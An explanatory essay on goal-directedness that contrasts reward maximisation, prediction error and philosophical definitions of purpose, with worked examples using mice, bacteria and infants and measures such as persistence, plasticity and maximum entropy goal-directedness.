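# Goal-directedness in intelligent and conscious systems: optimality, reward and prediction error

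## What it means for a system to have a goal, and what reward and prediction error are

A system is goal-directed, or purposive, if it tends to bring about a particular outcome because of its own organisation and can correct for some disturbances. A mouse that finds the cheese from any corner of a maze, and takes another route when someone blocks its usual path, is goal-directed, while a leaf that happens to blow onto the cheese is not. Philosophers, biologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all study goal-directedness, and they disagree about whether thermostats, single cells and computer programs have it.

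Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, describes the core of it with a football match. The ball may start anywhere in the stadium, and what the players do tends to bring it to one place, the goal. Many starting points lead to one end point, and the players get there around obstacles. (A marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from many starting points, so this cannot be the whole definition, but it is a fair first picture.)

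Much of the argument about goal-directedness is about two questions. The first is whether behaviour can serve a goal without being either the best possible or random. The second is whether we can define the goals of intelligent or conscious agents as maximising reward, or as minimising prediction error.

### Policy, utility, reward and value

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. A mouse sits in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then goes left or right.

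A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose this mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the agent prefers it, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The expected utility of the policy is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that flips a coin scores 0, and a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1. These scores matter only for comparing policies. If the utilities were 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, the three policies would score 0.8, 0.5 and 1, which puts them in the same order. Most people would say that the 0.8 mouse is trying to get the cheese, even though a better policy exists.

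Real mice take many steps, and for this case reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a system learns by trial and error, uses reward: a single number that the agent receives at each step. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

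The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the shorter route has a slightly higher value. With γ = 0, only the reward at the present step counts.

The value of a situation is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese one step away, the middle of the corridor has a value of 0.9 for a mouse that always goes the right way, 0.72 for one that does so with probability 0.8, and 0.45 for one that chooses by coin flip. The optimal policy has the highest expected return. Maximising reward is therefore a special case of maximising expected utility, in which the utility of a whole history is the sum of its rewards. Not every utility function can be written as a sum of rewards for individual steps, and theorists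 disagree about how many goals can.

A real mouse, though, gets a smell, a taste and some calories from cheese, not a number. If there is a reward signal, something in the mouse has to produce it. Formal models differ on where the reward comes from. In the standard model, the environment sends it. In another, which Murphy draws, the agent computes it by comparing its internal state with its goal. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) uses the simplest version of the second kind, in which the reward is 1 when the agent is in the goal state and 0 otherwise.

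### Two quantities called prediction error

"Prediction error" is the difference between what a system expected and what happened. Hundreds of brain studies use the term, but in *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation*, den Ouden, Kok and de Lange (2012) point out that perception and motivation researchers do not seem to mean the same thing by it.

Reward prediction error is about how well things are going. It is the reward obtained, plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before:

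$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive δ means the outcome was better than expected, and a negative δ means it was worse. The learner uses δ as a teaching signal, adding a fraction of it to its estimate after each step. Suppose an animal expects nothing, receives a treat worth 1, and learns at a rate of 0.2. The error is +1 and the estimate rises to 0.2. The next treat gives an error of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.36, and the one after that gives an error of 0.64. After twenty treats the estimate is about 0.99, and another treat barely changes it. If the next treat doesn't come, the error is about −0.99. Because the formula includes the value now expected, a sound that predicts a treat also produces a positive error, before the treat arrives.

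Sensory prediction error is the mismatch between what a system's model predicts it will sense and what it does sense. The simplest learning rule for it is much the same. In the theory of predictive coding, higher brain regions send predictions down and lower regions send errors back up. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* explains that the brain shifts its estimate in proportion to the error. This is an estimate of what is out there, not of its value to the animal. In an example from den Ouden and colleagues, a listener expects a series of rising tones but hears the same tone twice. The brain responds more strongly to the second tone, although a repeated sound would ordinarily produce less activity. Sensory areas respond even when an expected stimulus does not come.

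One measure of how badly a model did is surprise in the technical sense, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observation. The two quantities differ in a simple case. An animal sits in a box where, on each trial, one event either happens or does not. A treat is worth 1, a puff of air in the face −1 and a faint click 0, and nothing else follows.

| What happens | Probability the model gave it | Reward expected | Reward prediction error | Surprise |
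|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treat, unexpectedly | 0.01 | 0.01 | +0.99 | 4.6 |
| A treat, as expected | 0.99 | 0.99 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| No treat, though expected | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 4.6 |
| A puff of air, unexpectedly | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.99 | 4.6 |
| A click, unexpectedly | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |

The unexpected treat gives both a positive reward prediction error and a large surprise (−ln 0.01 = 4.6). The missing treat, the puff of air and the click give exactly the same surprise, even though the first two are bad and the click is neutral. As den Ouden and colleagues put it, a percept can be more or less surprising "but never better or worse than expected".

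Sensory prediction errors can have a direction, so the common textbook summary that reward errors are signed and sensory errors are unsigned is not quite right. In *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability*, Leonardon, Kasavica and colleagues (2025) played mice a sound that predicted a touch on the whiskers at 30% intensity. On 15% of later trials the touch came at 90% instead, and 63 of the 703 neurons imaged in the parietal cortex responded to the mismatch. In a separate session the touch was weaker than the sound had predicted, and neurons responded to that as well. The direction of these errors is "more touch" or "less touch" than predicted, whereas the sign of a reward error shows whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted.

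Minimising reward prediction error is different from maximising reward. A learner that drives its reward prediction errors towards zero learns to forecast reward accurately, even if the reward is low or absent. A mouse in a box where cheese never comes will soon stop expecting cheese, and its errors will fall to zero. Sensory prediction error, the mismatch between predicted and actual sensation, can shrink in two ways. A cold animal that predicts warmth can revise the prediction, or it can walk into the sun. Active inference builds on the second option. It is the theory that perception and action both serve to minimise free energy, a computable upper bound on surprise.

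### Description, mechanism and definition

"A mouse maximises reward" can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them.

The description claim is that the mouse behaves as if it maximised reward. Taken alone, this claim is very easy to satisfy. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, note that every system with outputs can be read this way. On this reading, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock has the goal of rolling down the hill. Mathematically, if the reward is zero at every step whatever happens, every policy earns the maximum total of zero, so every policy is optimal. The description claim is informative only when something limits the choice of reward function. MacDermott and colleagues require the description to help predict behaviour, a requirement they take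 from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of when it is right to ascribe mental states. "It will go to the cheese" meets this requirement for the 0.8 mouse, because it predicts the mouse's behaviour better than a coin flip.

The mechanism claim is that something inside the mouse computes the quantity and uses it. Testing this claim requires evidence from inside the animal, and the best-known evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts a 1997 report by Schultz, Dayan and Montague on dopamine neurons in macaques. In that report, 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for one, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change their firing at a fully expected reward. These responses match the pattern of δ, but that pattern could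 be a by-product.

Animals that know one cue predicts food normally learn little about a second cue added to it, because they already expect the food. When Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats in this situation, the rats did learn about the second cue. The artificial signal had the same effect on learning as a real prediction error.

Researchers disagree about how much of dopamine's role the reward prediction error account explains. Dudhabhate and Costa also list experiments in which dopamine supports learning without any reward, and Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the account in its original form "probably too simple". But the commentary *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) argues that newer findings support the account if the errors are computed from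 what the animal believes about the task. There seems to be strong evidence that brains compute something like a reward prediction error and learn from it, though the claim that dopamine carries no other signal seems poorly supported.

Proving either the mechanism claim or the description claim would leave the other open. A mouse early in its training may compute the prediction error δ correctly and still behave poorly, while the rock loses height all the way down the hill without computing anything.

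The strongest claim is that having a goal is, by definition, maximising reward or minimising prediction error. Brain recordings cannot establish this, because they show how some animals work, not what every system with a goal must do. One clear case of a system that has a goal without maximising or minimising the proposed quantity would refute the definition. Some biologists and philosophers start from a different idea. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose designer specifies its goal in advance, with a living system, whose own organisation generates its most basic goal of keeping itself in existence. On such a view, a game-playing program could compute rewards perfectly and have no goal of its own. Gershman doubts that a single ultimate objective covers all intelligence, and suggests that the ability to make up new objectives may be what distinguishes human intelligence.

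### The training signal and the goal

The signal that shaped a system while it learned is distinct from what the system now pursues. In Murphy's general scheme, a learning algorithm uses the reward to slowly adjust the policy's parameters, and the policy picks each action from the agent's internal state and those parameters. Reward need not appear in the rule for acting, so the policy keeps picking actions if someone switches off the learning and removes the reward.

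Suppose a trainer always puts the cheese under a small lamp, sometimes at the left end of the corridor and sometimes at the right. A mouse that has learned to go to the cheese and a mouse that has learned to go to the lamp earn the same reward on every trial, so the training record cannot distinguish them. They behave differently only when the trainer puts the lamp at one end and the cheese at the other. The fact that a mouse was trained on cheese is therefore evidence, sometimes good evidence, of what it pursues, but not proof. Designers can try to make a system pursue the intended goal by giving the policy an explicit goal and computing the reward from it, but they still need to test whether the trained system follows that goal in new surroundings.

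### Intelligence, goal-directedness and consciousness

Intelligence here means the capacity to solve a wide range of problems. Consciousness means having experiences, in the sense that there is something it is like to be in pain or to smell cheese. Both differ from having a goal, and a system can plausibly have one of these without another. A thermostat that brings a room back to 20° after someone opens a window is goal-directed in a minimal sense, but it isn't intelligent, and we have no reason to think it is conscious. A program that forecasts rain very accurately is skilled at a hard problem but does nothing to bring rain about. A person lying in bed listening to the rain is conscious but may, for the moment, be pursuing no goal.

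Experiments can easily confuse a system's goal with its capacity to reach it, because both affect success. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, insist that a measure of goal-directedness should separate wanting an outcome from being able to reach it. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want cheese but seldom find it, while a healthy one may ignore cheese because it has just eaten. Abel and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires agency or agency requires intelligence. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether it is possible to want cheese without being aware of it. The formal definitions of policy, value and prediction error do not mention experience, so using them to answer that question would require a further theory of what experience is and what it does.

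## Philosophical definitions of purposive behaviour and their counterexamples

Since the 1940s, philosophers and scientists have tried to define goal-directedness in a way that covers the clear cases and excludes things like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. They usually propose a definition and then look for counterexamples, either something that fits the definition but plainly has no goal, or something that plainly has a goal but doesn't fit.

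### Feedback, flexibility, coordination and programmes

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. They admitted that this was vague and picked out a narrower class of behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A system of this kind detects the difference between its present state and the goal, and acts to reduce it. A target-seeking torpedo does this, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement does not tend towards any final condition.

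A machine guided by feedback can still miss its target if it overcorrects and swings more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have cerebellar disease, whose hands swing wider as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. A snake's strike is a harder case for the definition. It looks purposeful, but it is so fast that nothing the snake sees during the strike can alter the movement. One can save the definition by counting what the snake saw beforehand as feedback, but then feedback no longer means continuous correction.

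Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and Richard Braithwaite (1953) looked at the pattern of behaviour instead. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, a survey by Lee and McShea (2020), reports that Sommerhoff required a system to modify its behaviour with respect to its target, and Braithwaite required movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Later writers speak of plasticity, which is reaching the goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence, which is getting back on course after a disturbance. A student shows plasticity if she walks to a lecture from either the dining hall or her room, and persistence if she stops to greet a friend and then walks on. An observer can test for both without knowing anything about the mechanism. But a marble in a bowl also passes both tests, since it returns to the bottom from any point on the side and after any push that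 leaves it in the bowl.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, tried to exclude the marble by looking at how a system's parts work together. Suppose a system is in a goal state that depends on the states of its parts. Nagel calls a change in one part a primary variation if it would take the system out of the goal state with the other parts unchanged. He counts the system as goal-directed if the other parts then change in a way that keeps it in the goal state or returns it there. Human blood, for example, stays at about 90% water because the kidneys, muscles and skin adjust their activity when the proportion rises or falls.

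Nagel added that the states of the parts must be independent of one another, apart from the way the system connects them. Tugby, in *Teleology*, illustrates this with the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine and the arms can turn at any combination of speeds, so the coordination comes from the connection. The marble's position and the restoring force on it cannot be separated in this way, because the laws of motion determine the force from the position. At a small distance x from the centre of a bowl with radius of curvature R, the force on a marble of mass m is roughly mgx/R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

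The condition works for this case, though Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds it "somewhat obscure". Tugby points out that Nagel and Braithwaite, who already accepted that goal-directedness comes in degrees, could more simply have said that the marble has a very small amount of it. The marble compensates only for pushes within the bowl, whereas a homing missile can compensate for many changes.

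According to the biologist Ernst Mayr, an evolved internal programme, usually a genetic one, starts a goal-directed process and guides it towards an endpoint, where it stops. A salmon swims to the stream where it hatched because of instructions it already carries, so its future arrival doesn't have to cause its present swimming. Learning can modify some programmes, which Mayr called open.

Nagel replied that the knee reflex is programmed too and has no goal. Okasha objects that genes react to their surroundings far too much for the genome to be literally a programme. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues add in *Mistakes in action* (2025) that genes direct song in some bird species while others learn it, and that philosophers shouldn't settle by definition what biologists have to find out. This seems decisive against a strictly genetic definition. An open programme could cover learned song, but it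 is then hard to say what "programme" excludes.

### Goals that do not exist or cannot be reached

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal-object, which counts against defining purposive behaviour by feedback or by plasticity. A knight who spends years looking for the Holy Grail surely has a goal. But if there is no Grail, no signal from it can correct the knight's course, and there are no alternative routes to it.

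Nagel required that a goal-directed system be able to find some combination of its parts' states that achieves the goal. Douglas Ehring (1984) objected that a system can have an impossible goal. For centuries geometers had the goal of constructing, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882.

One repair is to define a system's goal by what it would do rather than what it does. Scheffler described a dog that is shut in a cave and paws at the door. Perhaps leaving is the dog's goal because the dog would leave if someone opened the door, even if nobody ever does. Tugby develops an objection from Lowell Nissen. Suppose it is freezing outside, and the dog would feel the cold on its nose and stay in. Leaving was still its goal while it pawed, although it would not have left. We could add "provided that its goal did not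 change", but this uses the word we are trying to define. Adding "in ideal conditions" is also circular, though less obviously, because we need to know what the dog wants before we can say which conditions are ideal.

I would be a mistake to conclude that such tests are useless.

A dog that walks out on nineteen of twenty mild days was very probably pawing to get out. The test therefore provides evidence of the dog's purpose, but the objection is that it doesn't define what having a purpose is.

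Another repair requires the system to contain a representation of its goal. In Fred Adams's version, the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, so a thermostat set to 20° has the goal of reaching 20° even when the boiler is broken. This deals easily with the knight and the geometers, who have ideas of what they are looking for. Tugby doubts that a dial represents anything to a thermostat, and suggests that goal-directedness is often a real power of a system that we cannot define in other terms. Okasha is more hopeful about representation, because cognitive scientists already study unconscious representations. But if a tadpole's growth into a frog is goal-directed, this definition requires something in the tadpole, presumably its genome, to represent a frog.

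### The intentional stance and imperfect rationality

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks instead when it is useful to treat something as having goals. In principle, we can predict a chess computer's next move from its physics (the physical stance) or its program (the design stance), but neither is practical if the computer is good. Its opponent does better to work out the best move given the position, the rules and the aim of checkmate. This is the intentional stance, in which we ascribe information and goals to a system and predict that it will do what is most rational given them. Anything we can usefully predict this way is an intentional system, whatever goes on inside it.

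"Rational" here means optimally designed relative to a goal and a set of constraints, so the method begins by assuming optimality. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we predict it will go to the cheese. But we can revise this assumption. Dennett says we start with a high regard for a chess computer's rationality and lower our estimate when its play shows flaws. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 therefore still counts as an intentional system, although it is not optimal.

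*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011; first published in 1981) criticises this "infatuation with idealized rationality". People make mistakes, and often the same ones. In a task by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or only E. They have the goal of checking the rule but go about it in a predictably wrong way. Stich (1985) also rejects philosophical arguments that no experiment could show people to be irrational.

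Dennett replied, in outline, that belief ascriptions become unclear exactly where people go wrong. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, there may be no fact about which false belief he had, and we need the design stance to explain the slip. That is plausible for many slips, but it doesn't make the boy's goal unclear, since he was trying to give the right change.

Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) weakens the requirement so that an agent must take some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. No finite mind could meet the ideal standard. Using a truth table to check the consistency of beliefs built from 100 simple statements would require 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion rows a second. Cherniak's condition still excludes an agent that never does anything appropriate to its supposed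 goals. It doesn't specify how many of the appropriate actions an agent must take, and perhaps no definition could.

With this change, the intentional stance withstands Stich's objection fairly well, because optimality becomes a first guess about an agent rather than a condition for being one. *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016) also objects that Dennett's attribution of rationality is circular, and that appealing to evolution does not solve the problem. A mouse that ignores cheese may be irrational or just not hungry, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone. Dennett accepts that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other, but thinks that the animal's survival needs and the regularities in its behaviour constrain them.

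The intentional stance may also be too permissive, because it works even on a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 65 degrees Fahrenheit and "thinks" that closing a switch will help. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would use such terms only where they unify episodes that have nothing else in common. This would exclude the thermostat, which does one thing for one reason, but not an animal that seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, because a physiologist might see no unity in those episodes.

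Successfully predicting a behaviour also does not show what mechanism produces it. *Portia* spiders make detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, as if they had planned the route. But Okasha cites experiments which found that they follow a rule of thumb based on the horizontal lines in view.

### Why purpose requires possible failure

Hill and colleagues argue that the possibility of getting things right or wrong is integral to goal-directedness. They count it as a mistake when a blood clot forms in a healthy artery or fails to form in a wound. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain that if a system's goal were whatever state it finally settles into, no system could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

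This leads to an argument against making optimality a condition of purpose. If having a goal required choosing the best available means to it, nobody could choose badly in pursuit of a goal. People obviously do, so optimality cannot be a condition. The argument requires an agent that fails through its own choice, because failure alone is compatible with always choosing well. The best possible poker player, for example, still loses hands through bad luck.

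Infants provide a counterexample in the A-not-B task, which the psychologist Jean Piaget devised. An adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches, but after a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. Infants make this error more often after more A trials, and significantly less often if they stand up for the B trials. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between a motor memory of reaching to A and a short-term memory of the toy at B.

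Barandiaran and Rama think that the infant is nevertheless trying to get the toy, because its behaviour meets three requirements. The behaviour must start in relation to the goal. It must be adjustable along the way, and infants do redirect a reach if someone moves the target. Finally, how it ends must depend on whether the goal is met. After success the agent moves on, and after failure it tries again, tries something else or gives up. A washing machine stuck on one cycle doesn't meet this last requirement. Infants look at the adults more after a wrong search, and after several trials they correct the error. The most direct evidence would be an infant who finds location A empty and immediately tries B. Little research has been published on this, although experimenters told Barandiaran and Rama that it sometimes happens.

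A defender of optimality could say that the infant does the best it can with a weak memory, or that its real goal is to repeat a familiar movement. Either explanation might be true, but it needs independent evidence about the infant's memory or wishes. If we can choose the limits and the goal after seeing the behaviour, we can describe any behaviour as optimal, just as every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero.

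### Norms from self-maintenance

Something counts as a mistake only relative to a standard. A thermostat's standard comes from its owner, but an infant seems to have its own. Barandiaran and Rama derive an organism's own standard from self-maintenance. A living body has to keep rebuilding itself, and its organs rely on each other to do so. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump at a suitable rate, so a heart that pumps too slowly fails by the organism's own standard.

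They extend this to behaviour. Habits grow stronger with use and depend on other habits. Together they form a network that an agent must maintain to remain the agent it is. Particular goals belong to this network as means to further goals. A party guest who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass may try the fridge, the pantry, a shop and a café, and may give up the drink if there is another way to feel at home at the party.

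Unlike the feedback and programme definitions, this account explains why the standard is the agent's own. It has two problems. The first is that a homing torpedo does nothing to maintain itself. Barandiaran and Rama accept that artefacts may be called goal-directed but deny that they are genuinely purposeful, so they separate two terms that most of the other authors treat as equivalent. The second is that some goals work against survival. Hill and colleagues mention self-sacrifice, and a hunger striker is a human example. Barandiaran and Rama could answer that the striker maintains an identity while harming the body. They would then have to say what maintains an identity without merely inferring it from what the person does, which looks difficult.

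### Random search and deliberate randomising

Rosenblueth and colleagues divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Purely random behaviour does not count as purposeful because it would be the same wherever the goal was. Reaching a goal is therefore not enough to make behaviour purposeful. Lee and McShea note that even a random walk on a line or a plane will eventually reach any given point if nothing blocks or repels it. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, someone comes across a 50-euro note in the street but was not walking there in order to find it.

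It is less clear whether a random search that stops on success is purposive. Suppose there are ten boxes, one with cheese in it. A mouse opens boxes at random, forgetting which it has tried, and stops when it finds the cheese. It needs ten tries on average, and finds the cheese within twenty with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Another mouse opens boxes in the same way but ignores the cheese and never stops, so at any moment it is at the right box with probability 0.1.

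The mouse that stops when it finds the cheese is not optimal, since remembering the empty boxes would reduce its average to 5.5 tries. It still seems to be looking for the cheese, although it chooses every box at random. If someone moves the cheese before the mouse finds it, the mouse ends up at the new place, and if someone carries the mouse away from the cheese, it starts searching again. Random choices rule out purpose only if the goal affects no part of the behaviour, including when it starts and stops.

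However, stopping in one place is not sufficient for behaviour to be purposive. A speck of dust may drift at random around a room until it lands on flypaper, but the glue would hold almost anything that light. The mouse stops because of how it is organised, and it might not stop at all if it had just eaten.

Deliberate randomising raises a different problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues remark that random shooting can be "deliberately purposeless", which is puzzling if someone does it on purpose. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses each option with probability 1/3 will break even on average against any opponent. Against an opponent who always plays paper, a player who chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time will lose half the rounds and win only a quarter. Choosing uniformly at random is therefore the safest policy. A player who chooses by throwing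 a die, and replaces it on finding that it is loaded, is correcting for a disturbance. The player has a goal in throwing the die, even though no single throw is aimed at getting rock rather than paper.

Random behaviour can therefore be optimal. Randomness counts against purpose when it reflects the lack of a policy for reaching the goal, but not when it is part of such a policy. A roulette wheel also produces random numbers, but the purpose they serve belongs to the casino, which checks the wheel for bias.

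### Functions, goals and the limits of intuition

Okasha suggests that philosophers turned from goals to functions partly because cybernetics went out of fashion, partly because the definitions of goal-directedness had problems, and partly because philosophers of science wanted to analyse the words biologists use. Biologists use "function" constantly and "goal-directed" much less, although "goal-directed" is common in neuroscience and psychology.

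"Goal" and "function" also apply to different things. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, because goals belong to behaviours and processes. When a behaviour has both, they may differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light. The philosopher Larry Wright said that their goal is to keep the light constant, as experiments with lamps could show, while the function is to secure oxygen. Okasha says the advantage is more likely to be escape from predators, but accepts that goal and function can differ in this way. Natural selection can favour a behaviour for an effect that the animal does not track, much as a mouse rewarded with cheese may learn to follow a lamp.

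Okasha also takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto nature. Explaining how a tadpole becomes a frog does not explain how a salmon finds its stream, and psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none. These processes may have in common only the impression they make on us. Okasha thinks goal-directedness is an objective kind only if the processes share something internal, such as a representation of the goal. This requirement may be too strong, because flight is a real property of both bats and insects even though they fly by different mechanisms.

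Tugby doubts that arguments from counterexamples can lead to firm conclusions, because they rely on intuitions about what a concept covers. This doubt seems justified for the marble and the thermostat. People who disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal can agree on every fact about how it works, so further observation won't settle the question, and an engineer and a biologist might reasonably classify it differently. The doubt seems too pessimistic for the knight and the infant. Hardly anyone would deny that they have goals, and a definition that implied otherwise would be describing a different concept. Lee and McShea propose postponing the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and instead measuring persistence and plasticity in systems that nearly everyone agrees are goal-directed.

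## Measuring purpose between random and optimal behaviour

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, we should be able to measure how much of it a system has. One way is to track the system's progress towards a goal that the investigator already knows. Another is to test how much better we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has a particular goal.

### Persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea put a number on persistence by comparing a system with one that moves at random. Suppose that G of its N moves bring it closer to the goal, and that a random mover in the same place would get closer with probability R. Persistence is then

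$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

Persistence is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move brings the system closer. On an open line, half of random moves bring the system closer (R = 0.5), so a system that gets closer on 75% of its moves has a persistence of 0.5. The correction for chance matters most near walls. A bacterium at the edge of a dish will usually move towards food at the centre whether or not the food attracts it, because it can't go any further out.

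Plasticity compares a system with one that always takes the shortest path. To calculate it, Lee and McShea plot typical path length against starting distance, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds two centimetres to the path, plasticity is 0.5.

They applied both measures to recordings of *Escherichia coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. These bacteria swim straight, then tumble and set off in a random direction, but they swim for longer before tumbling when the concentration is rising. In one typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 half-second moves (52.3%) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel.

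Each move is therefore almost a coin flip, but the small bias adds up. If the moves were independent and equally long, 10,000 of them would bring a bacterium about 450 moves closer to its goal, give or take about 100. A random swimmer would on average make no progress. The bacteria also had fairly high plasticity, 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another further up the gradient.

In the second demonstration, a person searched 40 times for a heat source hidden under a metal plate, moving one finger along a grid on the plate. On average the person began to feel the heat about four grid units (10 cm) away. Between two and three units from the source, 101 of 154 moves (65.6%) went closer, compared with 43.6% expected by chance. Persistence at that distance was 0.39. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.48 at distances of one to four units, and from 0.09 to 0.26 at four to twelve. Plasticity was only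 0.18, because each extra unit of distance added almost six steps to the path.

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness has degrees, since persistence took many values and was higher where the person could feel the heat. They also conclude that it has at least two parts, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had high persistence and low plasticity. They use two imaginary people to explain how this can happen. One makes tiny zigzags, nearly all of which help a little, so persistence is high but the path is very long. The other mostly drifts sideways but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal.

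The evidence that goal-directedness comes in degrees is good, but the evidence that it has separate parts is weaker because of how the plasticity scores were calculated. The scores included only bacteria that reached the finishing line during the recording. Lee and McShea see no reason why this should bias the slope, but long, wandering paths from far away seem the most likely to be missing, which would make plasticity look higher. For the person, they measured the starting distance in a straight line but the path in grid steps. A source three units across and four up is five units away but takes at least seven steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher would score less than 1. These problems probably don't explain the whole difference, and the imaginary people show that the two measures can diverge. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species because their tasks were so different.

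Lee and McShea accept that neither measure can show whether a system has a goal. Even the marble would score 1 on both if its bowl were full of syrup, because it would slide straight to the bottom.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. They begin with a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and shows which affect which. For the mouse in the corridor, the variables are where the cheese is (S), which way the mouse goes (D), and whether it gets the cheese (T). S affects D because the mouse can smell the cheese, and S and D together determine T. They then pick D as the possible decision and choose a candidate utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

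MacDermott and colleagues next work out what behaviour this goal predicts. They make a separate prediction for every level of competence, because if they assumed that a mouse with the goal always goes to the cheese, a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis. For each expected utility that some policy can attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does.

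We can measure the randomness of a policy by its entropy, −Σ p(d) ln p(d), where p(d) is the probability of action d. To find the highest entropy for a given expected utility, we add a multiplier β for the expected utility and a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p(d) to zero gives

$$-\ln p(d) - 1 + \beta U(d) - \lambda = 0$$

so p(d) is proportional to e to the power βU(d). Dividing by the total gives the soft-optimal policy:

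$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d',\, s]}}$$

When β = 0, the agent chooses completely at random. As β grows, better actions become more likely, and in the limit the agent always chooses the best one. A negative β favours worse actions. In tasks with many steps, the expected utility in the formula must also account for later soft-optimal choices.

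Finally, they find the β that best predicts the actual policy π and compare its predictions with chance. For a single choice between n actions, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is

$$\text{MEG}(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

For the mouse, the soft-optimal probability of going to the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). If the mouse goes there 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 0.8, so e^2β = 4 and β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log probability of its moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting by coin flip gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

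| Probability of going to the cheese | Expected utility | Best β | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 | −0.69 |

We can read the score as the average evidence each move provides for the goal over pure chance. Twelve moves by the 0.8 mouse typically raise the odds in favour of the goal about tenfold, while twelve moves by a mouse that always goes to the cheese raise them about 4,000-fold. The 0.8 mouse is thus clearly neither random nor optimal, but it takes more moves than the optimal mouse to tell apart from a random one.

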